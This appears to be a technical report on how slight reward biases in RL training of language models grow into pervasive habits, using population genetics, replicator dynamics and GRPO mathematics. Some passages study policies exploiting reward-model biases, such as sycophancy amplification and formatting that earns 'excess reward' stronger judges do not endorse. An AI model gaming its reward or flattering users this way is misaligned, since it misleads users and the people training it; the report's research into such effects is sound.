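# How weak reward biases grow into pervasive habits under repeated optimization

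## Reinforcement learning and population genetics: the basics

When a training reward slightly favours one kind of metaphor, the trained language model may use it almost everywhere. The question is when this happens, how fast, and how far it goes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. A reward meant for a single playful personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them, and the words then became more common outside that personality too.

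Population geneticists have studied a similar problem since the early twentieth century. They ask what happens to a gene variant whose carriers leave slightly more offspring than everyone else, when luck also affects who leaves offspring. Only some of their mathematics applies to training language models, but at least one laboratory, Reflection AI, already uses it. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts how behaviours will change during training from how common each one is at the start and how strongly the reward favours it.

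A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. It therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses the policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. A habit is any feature of responses that someone can recognise and count, such as a word, a format, or agreement with the user. Its prevalence, p, is the share of rollouts that have it.

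### One training step

Textbook reinforcement learning has an agent act, watch the world change, and act again. Training a language model is usually simpler. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the prompts come from a dataset, a whole response counts as a single action, and one reward arrives at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version described here, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It runs like this:

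1. The trainer (the program that runs the process) picks a prompt.
2. The current policy generates a group of G rollouts for that prompt, each sampled independently. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The scorer may be a program that checks an answer, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human or AI judgements.
4. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that rollout scored than the others in its group.
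5. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the first contains the metaphor. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the differences were ten times smaller, with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the advantages would be the same. The effect of a reward gap depends on its size relative to the spread within the group, which is a large part of why it can be misleading to call a reward preference "slight". If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from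 the group.

The update itself is

Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the prompt, yᵢ for the rollout and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability the policy gives it. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that rollout more probable. The advantage sets how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards, and the learning rate η (one millionth in *DeepSeekMath*) keeps the step small. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The formula therefore cannot separate the sentence that earned the reward from the metaphor standing next to it.

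Working implementations add refinements, mainly a clipping rule that limits how much any one rollout can move the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate that clipping does not change the average direction of training as long as the steps are small. The basic step is still in use. Reflection AI trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, with a GRPO-style method, and Lambert notes that GSPO, a newer variant, keeps GRPO's advantage formula. Beam's largest reinforcement learning run generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, a scale at which a habit can develop without a large push in any single step.

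Two other parts of training matter for what follows. The first is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model from the start of reinforcement learning. The KL divergence between the two is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. The trainer multiplies this divergence by a strength β and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximises. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

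The other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses, including any habits they contain. SFT does not compare responses within a group. In *DeepSeekMath*'s common notation for training methods, every SFT example has a weight of 1, whereas a GRPO rollout's weight depends on its advantage. SFT normally comes before reinforcement learning, so it sets how common each habit is when reinforcement learning begins. Reflection AI gave Beam's coding and reasoning model a short SFT phase on responses from an earlier version of the model, after filtering them for correctness and quality.

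### Variants, selection and drift

Individuals in a population may carry different variants of the same gene, and a variant's frequency, also written p here, is the share of individuals that carry it. Fitness describes how well carriers reproduce compared with others. *Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024) illustrates fitness with beetles. Birds eat more red beetles than dark ones, so each red beetle leaves two offspring on average and each dark beetle leaves three. If the two colors start in equal numbers, the ratio of dark to red is 3/2 after one generation and 9/4 after two. The ratio grows by a factor of 3/2 each generation. This factor is the relative fitness of the dark variant, and subtracting one gives its selection coefficient, s = 0.5.

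Real selection coefficients are much smaller, typically around 0.01, but the arithmetic is the same. Selection multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, p/(1 − p), by 1 + s every generation. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, therefore rises by ln(1 + s), which is very nearly s when s is small. Under steady selection, p follows an S-shaped curve over time, while the log-odds follows a straight line whose slope is approximately the selection coefficient.

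To include chance, population geneticists start from the Wright–Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. In each generation, N offspring replace all N individuals, and each offspring copies the variant of a parent drawn at random. Several offspring may share a parent, and some individuals may have no offspring. If a variant has frequency p, its number of copies in the next generation follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its expected frequency stays at p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N.

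If 10 of 100 individuals carry a neutral variant, one that doesn't affect reproduction, the next generation of 100 will have 10 carriers on average, give or take about 3. Over several generations the count might go 10, 13, 11, 7, 8. Nothing pulls it back towards 10, because once there are 13 carriers, the expected number in the next generation is 13. This random change, called drift, can stop only when the variant has vanished or everyone carries it, which is called fixation. A neutral variant's chance of fixation equals its starting frequency, here one in ten. A variant with a single carrier is far more likely to vanish quickly, with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of being lost after one generation because none of the 100 offspring came from that carrier.

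If the variant has an advantage of s = 0.1, each carrier counts as 1.1 parents in the draw, and the chance that a given offspring copies a carrier rises from 10 per cent to 11/101, or 10.9 per cent. Without drift, the count would go 10, 10.9, 11.9, 12.9, 14.0. In the first generation, selection adds about one carrier while drift scatters the count by three in either direction, so nobody watching a single generation could tell the favoured variant from the neutral one. After twenty generations, selection alone would have raised the count to about 43, while a neutral variant would have scattered around 10 with a standard deviation of about 13. Selection's effect builds up faster because it always pushes the count in the same direction, whereas the steps of drift partly cancel.

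### How the two vocabularies correspond

To apply population genetics to a language model, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each prompt-response pair as a member of a population and its probability as its share of that population. An update multiplies each share by the ratio of the pair's new probability to its old one. These ratios average 1 across the population because the shares must still add up to 1.

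Suppose a habit has a prevalence of 10 per cent, and one update multiplies the probability of responses that show it by 1.05 on average. Its prevalence rises to 10.5 per cent, and its log-odds rises by 0.054. In this report, a habit's "selection coefficient" is its gain in log-odds per update. The calculation doesn't depend on how the update works, so it holds for GRPO, SFT or editing the parameters by hand, provided the update gives no probability to responses that had none before.

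The idea is older than language models. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to a 2015 paper by Bloembergen and colleagues, under the name "population-policy equivalence". The population is only a way of describing the policy, which is a single probability distribution with no individuals that breed or die. When a habit "spreads", probability has moved towards the responses that show it.

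| Population genetics | Reinforcement learning | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Habit | Exact, if a fixed rule sorts every response into "shows it" or "does not" |
| Frequency | Prevalence | Exact, for a fixed set of prompts |
| Fitness | Reward | Loose: reward acts only through the advantage and the update |
| Generation | Update | Exact for certain idealised updates; loose for GRPO on a real network |
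| Mutation | Exploration | Loose: sampling finds rare responses but does not create new ones |
| Finite population | Finite number of rollouts | Loose: the sampling noise has the same form, but only a fraction of it reaches the policy |

Fitness is an outcome, the number of offspring, and its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. Reward is one of the causes of that factor, and mistaking it for fitness is the most tempting error in the table. A reward of 0.6 gives a response a positive advantage in a group of weak rollouts and a negative one in a group of strong rollouts. The KL penalty also affects how the policy changes.

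Whether an update behaves like a generation of selection depends on the algorithm. The standard description of selection without chance or mutation is the replicator equation, in which each variant's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population average. For one habit against its absence this reads dp/dt = s·p(1 − p), the straight line in log-odds again. An update that multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its value, then rescales the total to 1, is the usual discrete-time version of the equation, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) points out. Rad and colleagues arrive at the same rule by maximising the average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the policy as it stood one update earlier. (That is a different penalty from the one described above, which measures distance from a fixed reference model.)

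The replicator equation also follows from natural-gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how far the distribution moves rather than how far the parameters move. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this and shows that ordinary gradient ascent, which plain GRPO follows, produces a "warped" version of the equation. In the two-way case, Rad and colleagues find that the warping is one extra factor of p(1 − p), so for the same gap in advantage, the log-odds of a habit at 1 per cent prevalence moves about 25 times more slowly than that of a habit at 50 per cent. A rare response is reinforced only when the policy happens to sample it, whereas a rare beetle passes on its full advantage every time it breeds.

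All these derivations assume small steps and a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. A neural network cannot do this because all its responses depend on the same parameters, so raising the probability of one shifts the probabilities of others, including responses to different prompts. Updates also do not follow one another as cleanly as Wright–Fisher generations do. In Beam's main run, for example, the sampled tokens came from policy versions that were on average five updates old.

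The analogy is weaker for mutation, which can introduce something that no one in the population carried before. Exploration, meaning random sampling from the policy, can only produce responses that already have some probability, and Rad and colleagues show that in their model a kind of response that starts at zero probability stays there. Common practice tightens this limit. For Beam's main run, Reflection AI sampled each token only from the most probable candidates that together made up 99 per cent of the probability, and the update did not directly raise or lower the probability of the excluded tokens. The company encountered this problem when it wanted Beam to admit ignorance. The initial policy rarely did so, which left almost nothing to reinforce, so the team first fine-tuned the model on examples, two-thirds of which were abstentions.

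Some trainers add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more responses and more closely resembles mutation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs this bonus with the replicator–mutator equation, the standard way of adding mutation to selection.

The remaining factor is chance. When a habit has prevalence p, the share of a group of G rollouts that shows it varies from group to group with variance p(1 − p)/G. This is the Wright–Fisher formula with G in place of N, and Rad and colleagues describe the resulting noise in training as a form of genetic drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, however, the sample is the next generation. With eight individuals and a variant at 10 per cent, the chance that no offspring inherits it is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, and the loss is permanent. A habit at 10 per cent prevalence is just as likely to be absent from a group of eight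 rollouts, but the policy still produces it about 10 per cent of the time afterwards, because one group moves the policy only by a small step in proportion to the learning rate. A policy trained on groups of eight therefore drifts far less than a population of eight would.

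## What counts as a slight preference

At least three numbers can describe how strongly a reward favours a habit, and a preference that looks slight by one can look strong by another. When someone reports that a slight bias became pervasive, it therefore matters which number was small.

The reward gap, Δr, is the mean reward of responses with the habit minus the mean reward of responses to the same prompts without it. It is measured in the reward model's own units, which differ between models. According to *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), the scores of ArmoRM, an open reward model, had a standard deviation of 0.022 on a set of article summaries. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.161. A gap of 0.02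 is therefore nearly a full standard deviation for ArmoRM but less than a hundredth of a standard deviation for the other model.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts gives a unitless number, which Reflection AI calls g. It estimates g from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning starts.

The win share is the percentage of comparisons in which the response with the habit outscores the one without it, by any margin. Most reward models learn from human choices between two responses, using an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out this assumption, which is that if two responses differ in score by d, people prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If a habit always adds 0.01 to the score of an otherwise identical response, people would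 prefer the response with the habit 50.25 per cent of the time under this assumption, but its win share would be 100 per cent.

### What else varies in the group

GRPO responds to g, the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four of eight rollouts carry the habit and score 0.01 higher than the other four, with no other differences in reward. Every reward is then 0.005 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.005. The four rollouts with the habit get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, as they would if the gap were 1.0. If the rollouts also differ in accuracy and clarity, so that their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 0.01 gap adds about 0.02 to the advantage, and g falls from 2 to 0.02.

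If the habit is unrelated to the other differences, a short formula covers both cases. Let q be the share of the group that carries the habit and σ the standard deviation that everything else produces. Then

g = Δr / √(σ² + q(1 − q)Δr²)

When σ is much larger than the gap Δr, g is roughly Δr/σ, so halving the gap halves g. When σ is zero, Δr cancels and g equals 1/√(q(1 − q)), however small the gap. In that case, g is 2 when half the rollouts carry the habit and about 3 when one in eight does.

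Groups with almost no other variation are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that eight attempts at the same problem would all be right or all be wrong 44 per cent of the time. If correctness is the whole reward, the model learns nothing from those groups. If the reward has a second, minor term, only that term varies, and dividing by the standard deviation turns its small differences into full-sized advantages. Beam's reward had such a term, a length penalty that favoured the shorter of two equally correct solutions. A judge's slight preference for a phrase would work in the same way. A filter that discards only groups with zero standard deviation would keep these groups, because the minor term still varies.

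Two hypothetical habits show how the rankings can flip. A polite sign-off adds 0.01 to the score of every response. An emoji adds 1.0 to three responses in ten and subtracts 0.2 from the other seven. In each case, half of the rollouts show the habit.

| Measure | Sign-off | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap, Δr | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Win share against the same response without the habit | 100% | 30% |
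| g when nothing else varies | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| g when other differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The measure of preference that matters depends on the optimiser. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimisation with a KL penalty, the habit becomes more common if its mean reward gap is positive. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends only on how the responses rank. Suppose the emoji lowered the reward by 0.6 when it failed, instead of by 0.2. Its mean gap would be −0.12, and weak training would make it rarer. But if the responses were otherwise equal, best-of-eight sampling would raise its prevalence from 50 to 73 per cent, because 73 per cent of groups would contain at least one response in which the emoji raised the reward.

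### Variants that drop the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to questions the model almost always gets right or wrong, since rewards for those questions vary little. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the group mean. In the example of eight rollouts, a gap of 0.01 then produces advantages of ±0.005 and a gap of 1.0 produces ±0.5, so a small gap produces small advantages. RLOO, another common method, compares each rollout with the mean of the others, which Bay and Yearick show is the same as subtracting the group mean, up to a constant factor.

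A group split seven to one moves the policy less than an evenly split group. Bay and Yearick prove this for rewards that take two values. If k of G rollouts have the higher reward, GRPO's update is the difference between the average gradients of the two kinds of rollout, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is 0.33 for seven to one and 0.5 for an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the division inflates advantages in a group split seven to one. The lone rollout does get a larger advantage, 2.65 compared with 1 in an even split, even though the group's update is smaller.

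Without the division, the factor for an even split is a quarter of the reward gap, which is 0.25 for a gap of 1.0 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. The division raises the factor to 0.5 in both cases, so at the same learning rate it doubles the effect of the large gap and multiplies the effect of the small one by 200.

The algorithm can strengthen a habit even when the reward neither favours nor penalises it. Liu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If a 1,000-token wrong answer and a 100-token wrong answer have the same negative advantage, each token in the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer. Dr. GRPO removes this division as well.

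### How reward models acquire biases

A reward model trained on human or AI choices can learn to favour any feature that is more common in the chosen responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data this takes. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained more models with a few extra pairs in which only the preferred response had the format. To measure the bias, they counted how often the formatted response won in 200 pairs that were identical except for the format. With an unbiased model, it would win about 50 per cent of the time.

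| Biased pairs added to the training data | Win share, lists | Win share, bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14 per cent was at most about a hundred pairs. That was enough to produce most of the bias towards lists, while the bias towards bold text rose slowly and then jumped. The researchers also read the 57.5 per cent in the first row as a bias that remained with all bold text removed from the data. The evidence for that is weak, because with 200 pairs a neutral model's result could differ from 50 per cent by up to about seven points by chance.

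In ordinary preference data, the imbalance is less extreme in each pair but affects a much larger share of the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

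Under the Bradley–Terry model, if annotators choose the structured response 65.5 per cent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. A reward model that learned this difference and no other between the two responses would score the structured one higher every time, giving it a win rate of 100 per cent instead of the annotators' 65.5. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, preference models favoured the structured version of a response in 89.5 per cent of cases.

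A bias with a high win share is not necessarily an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected three human votes on each of 100 response pairs per feature. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's only about 15 per cent of the time for structure, but more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

Attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older model often scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one, although it could not tell right from wrong at normal length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, penalised length so much that a short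 wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. All five models also penalised hedging, and their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

Most audits can find only the biases their designers thought to look for. One benchmark in *BiasReducer* (2026) covers length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Another consists of 1,000 pairs of responses in which people preferred the one that was shorter and no more heavily formatted. Neither would have detected the bias toward goblins in OpenAI's personality reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and keeps those that pass a counterfactual test. It identified six suspected biases from 50 scored pairs.

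### Counterfactual tests and correlations

In a counterfactual test, researchers score the same answer with and without a feature and attribute the difference in score to that feature. The feature must be the only thing that changes, which is hard to arrange. Zhang and colleagues deleted the formatting from existing responses. Features such as vagueness can't simply be deleted, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite the response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that traces of the rewriting would appear in both.

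The measured effect of a feature still depends on the rest of the response. Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 responses. Removing headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum. Either kind of formatting could largely make up for the loss of the other, so removing only list markers in an audit would have made their effect look slight.

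What counts as a slight preference also depends on the policy and the reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) measured how much excess reward, the part of a reward model's score that stronger judges did not endorse, disappeared when a program stripped out the formatting. For one pairing of policy and reward model, the share rose from minus 20 per cent at training step 100 to 35 per cent at step 600. For policies trained against a different reward model, it was at most 4 per cent.

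A correlation in rollouts compares responses that the policy wrote with the habit to responses that it wrote without it, and those usually differ in other ways too. For example, if a metaphor adds nothing to the score but the policy tends to use it in longer answers, which score 0.3 higher, the metaphor has a positive reward gap even though its counterfactual effect is zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues prefer counterfactual pairs because a correlation for one feature can reflect the effect of another.

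Correlations can also make a bias look weaker than it is. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and found that the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in reward. For a habit that is either present or absent, though, g is the within-group correlation divided by √(q(1 − q)). If half the rollouts show the habit, a correlation of 0.1 means g = 0.2, ten times the 0.02 in the example of eight rollouts. This conversion does not work for correlations pooled across prompts, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt.

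Training responds to the gap in rollouts, including whatever comes along with the habit. Wang and colleagues tested this directly. They altered the training labels of a reward model to raise or lower the value it gave to headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against the altered versions, they made two forecasts of how its responses would change. One used the counterfactual effect of each feature. The other used the covariance, within each prompt, between the feature and the change in reward. (For a habit that is present or absent, the covariance with reward is p(1 − p)Δr, so it carries the same information as the reward gap.)

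After 200 training steps from each of six starting policies, the covariance accounted for 82 per cent of the change in headers, list markers and length, while the counterfactual effects accounted for 50 per cent. Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the covariance accounted for 84 per cent of the change and the counterfactual effects for 7 per cent. Headers tend to appear in longer responses, so raising the value of headers also raised the scores of those responses, which a test that deletes headers does not detect.

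Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO and also checked how much dividing by the standard deviation mattered. Including it in the covariance forecast raised the share explained early in training from 86 to 90 per cent and made no difference by step 200. The extreme case of eight rollouts that differ only in the habit therefore poorly represents training on a reward model's graded scores, at least in this one small policy. It is more relevant where correctness dominates the reward and whole groups tie.

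## How fast a favoured habit spreads

If a reward favours a habit by the same amount at every update, how long the habit takes to become common depends on the learning rule and on how common it was at the start. Under the replicator equation, each tenfold reduction in the habit's starting frequency adds the same number of updates, whereas under the ordinary policy gradient, which plain GRPO follows, the same reduction multiplies the total number of updates by about ten. The simplest forms of both rules leave out chance and the KL penalty.

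### Steady selection

Let f₁ be the fitness of individuals that carry a variant and f₀ the fitness of everyone else. If carriers make up a share p of the population, the average fitness is f̄ = p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₀. The replicator equation for the carriers is then

dp/dt = p(f₁ − f̄)

Since f₁ − f̄ equals (1 − p)(f₁ − f₀), writing s for f₁ − f₀ gives

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

The share changes fastest at 50 per cent. Near zero there are few carriers to reproduce, and near 100 per cent there are few non-carriers left to replace. Switching to log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), removes this effect. A small change in p changes L by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the two factors cancel:

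dL/dt = s

Converting back to p gives the logistic curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀)·e⁻ˢᵗ)

where p₀ is the starting prevalence. A prevalence of 50 per cent corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the wait to reach it is ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/s. With s = 0.01 per update, a habit that starts at 10 per cent gets there in about 220 updates, and one that starts at 0.1 per cent in about 691. Making the habit a hundred times rarer roughly triples the wait.

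A Bayesian reasoner who adds up evidence for competing hypotheses also follows the replicator equation, with log-odds as the natural scale (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026, *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*). An update with s = 0.01 has the same effect as one observation that is 1 per cent more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

### Learning rules that match the replicator equation

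Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, connected this equation to reinforcement learning. Their learner picks an action, receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, and moves its probability of picking that action a fraction αu of the way towards 1, where α is a small step size. Suppose there are two actions, with payoffs u₁ and u₀. The learner picks the first with probability p, which raises p by αu₁(1 − p). Otherwise it picks the second, which lowers p by αu₀p. The average change is

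p·αu₁(1 − p) − (1 − p)·αu₀p = α(u₁ − u₀)·p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation with s = α(u₁ − u₀). Any single run also depends on which actions the learner happens to pick. As α shrinks to zero, the learner's path converges to the replicator curve over any fixed, finite stretch of rescaled time, according to the version of the theorem in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that the equation also arises in bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs), imitation in finite populations and selection in population genetics.

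A policy can also follow the rule in steps of any size. A softmax policy gives each kind of response a score, called a logit, and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If each update adds η times a response's advantage to its logit, the log-odds of a habit, which is the difference between the logits with and without it, rises by exactly η(A₁ − A₀). This update is called multiplicative weights, or Hedge, and the natural policy gradient takes the same step when every response has its own logit. The difference in mean advantage between rollouts with and without a habit is g, the reward gap in within-group standard deviations, so here s = ηg. The gap g stays roughly constant as long as other differences in reward account for most of the spread within each group.

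Multiplicative weights needs the advantage of every kind of response at every update, but a trainer learns only the advantages of the responses it samples. To compensate, it must divide each sampled advantage by the probability of sampling that response. A habit at 0.1 per cent prevalence appears about once in a thousand rollouts, and each time its advantage would be multiplied by a thousand. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels out of the ordinary softmax gradient but stays in the replicator version, which therefore has higher variance. They propose capping the correction, which gives an algorithm between the two.

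### The ordinary policy gradient

Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected reward, J = Σ π(a)r(a), where π(a) is the probability of response a and r(a) its reward. Raising the logit of response a slightly raises π(a) at a rate of π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other response b at a rate of π(a)π(b). Weighting these changes by their rewards and adding them up gives

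∂J/∂θₐ = π(a)(r(a) − r̄)

where θₐ is the logit of response a and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Each logit moves by its advantage multiplied by its probability. Under multiplicative weights it moves by the advantage alone.

Reflection AI used this rule to forecast how habits would change during training. Rewards with the habit sit g standard deviations above those without it, and advantages average zero. The mean advantage must therefore be g(1 − p) for rollouts with the habit and −gp for those without it. Each kind of response changes its log-weight, which plays the role of the logit, by κη × its share of rollouts × its mean advantage. (The constant κη describes how fast the training recipe learns, and Reflection AI fits it to one completed run.) The habit's log-weight goes up by κη·p·g(1 − p), and that of the alternative goes down by κη·(1 − p)·gp, which is the same amount. The log-odds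 is the difference between the two, so

dL/dt = 2κη·g·p(1 − p)

Reflection AI describes this as a "replicator-type" equation. The right-hand side does look like the replicator equation, but the left-hand side is the rate of change of log-odds, where the replicator equation has that of prevalence. Written for prevalence, Reflection AI's rule is

dp/dt = 2κη·g·[p(1 − p)]²

The habit's selection coefficient is therefore 2κηg·p(1 − p). It peaks when p is 50 per cent and almost vanishes when p is close to 0 or 100 per cent, even though the reward bias stays the same. On a plot of log-odds over time, a constant coefficient gives a straight line, while the softmax rule gives a curve that steepens until the habit reaches 50 per cent and then flattens.

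### How long each rule takes

Let c stand for 2κηg. Under the softmax rule, the number of updates a habit needs to go from p₀ to 50 per cent is

t = (1/c) × [(1 − 2p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For a rare habit, the first term is close to 1/p₀ and far larger than the second. Setting c to 0.04 makes the comparison fair, because both rules then raise the log-odds by 0.01 per update when the habit's frequency is 50 per cent.

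GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can offset part of the slow start. When the habit is the only source of variation in reward, g equals 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it grows as the habit becomes rarer. The log-odds then rises at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Rad and colleagues solve this case exactly for a checker that marks answers right or wrong without error. The last column of the table uses the same speed at 50 per cent.

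| Starting prevalence | Replicator equation | Softmax rule, constant g | Softmax rule, habit is the only reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 updates | 332 | 267 |
| 1% | 460 | 2,700 | 985 |
| 0.1% | 691 | 25,300 | 3,160 |
| 0.01% | 921 | 250,000 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes very large groups of rollouts, which makes rare habits appear to spread faster than they would in smaller groups. At 0.1 per cent prevalence, only about 6 per cent of groups of 64 rollouts contain the habit, and the other groups have no variation in it to learn from. Averaging Bay and Yearick's update factor over all groups of this size gives about a quarter of the speed that the formula assumes.

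After 1,000 updates of the replicator equation, a habit that started at 0.1 per cent has a prevalence of 96 per cent. Under the softmax rule with constant g, the same number of updates raises it only from 0.1 to 0.104 per cent, but a habit that started at 10 per cent reaches 95 per cent with the same g. Starting prevalence therefore matters far more in policy-gradient training than in natural selection. A round of SFT that raises a habit from 0.1 to 10 per cent, without changing the reward, can determine whether reinforcement learning makes it pervasive.

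Nearly 90 per cent of the 25,300 updates pass before the habit appears in 1 per cent of rollouts. Extrapolating from a short stretch of training can therefore give an estimate that is much too high or much too low. Extending the log-odds slope measured at 0.1 per cent gives about 173,000 updates to reach half of all rollouts, which is too high by a factor of seven. Applying the slope measured at 50 per cent in another run to the rare habit gives 691, too low by a factor of 37.

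### Slow starts in experiments

Mei, Xiao and colleagues measured this delay in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), using problems simple enough to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling noise. In one problem, a single option had a slightly higher reward than several equal alternatives. They lowered that option's starting probability and recorded how long the policy took to gain a tenth of the available improvement, which here meant the best option reaching a probability of 10 per cent. The time grew in inverse proportion to the starting probability, as expected from the table.

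For any learning rate up to 1, some starting policies provably need at least C/(Δ·p₀) updates, where Δ is the reward gap between the best option and the next best, p₀ is the best option's starting probability and C is a positive constant. Larger learning rates and normalised gradients did not work well as remedies, even on simple problems.

The delay can be much longer for tasks that require many decisions in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs such tasks, and exact gradients again do not prevent the delay. This result does not transfer directly to language-model training that treats a whole response as one action.

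### Several habits competing

The favoured response always gains, however slowly, when there are only two kinds of response, but it can lose ground when there are three. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies that both give a poor option a probability of 94 per cent. The other two options, one of which is the best, start at 5 per cent and 1 per cent in one policy and the reverse in the other. When the best option started at 5 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, ran the case where the best option starts at 1 per cent, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape the wrong option.

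The softmax gradient explains why. With the best option at 1 per cent and the second-best at 5 per cent, the policy's average reward is 0.149. The best option's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085, and the second-best's at 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038, more than four times as fast. The second-best option comes to dominate the policy, and the best one then has to displace it from a low probability with a reward advantage of only 0.1. Under the replicator equation the rates would be 0.851 and 0.751, so the best option's probability would rise relative to the second-best's from the first update.

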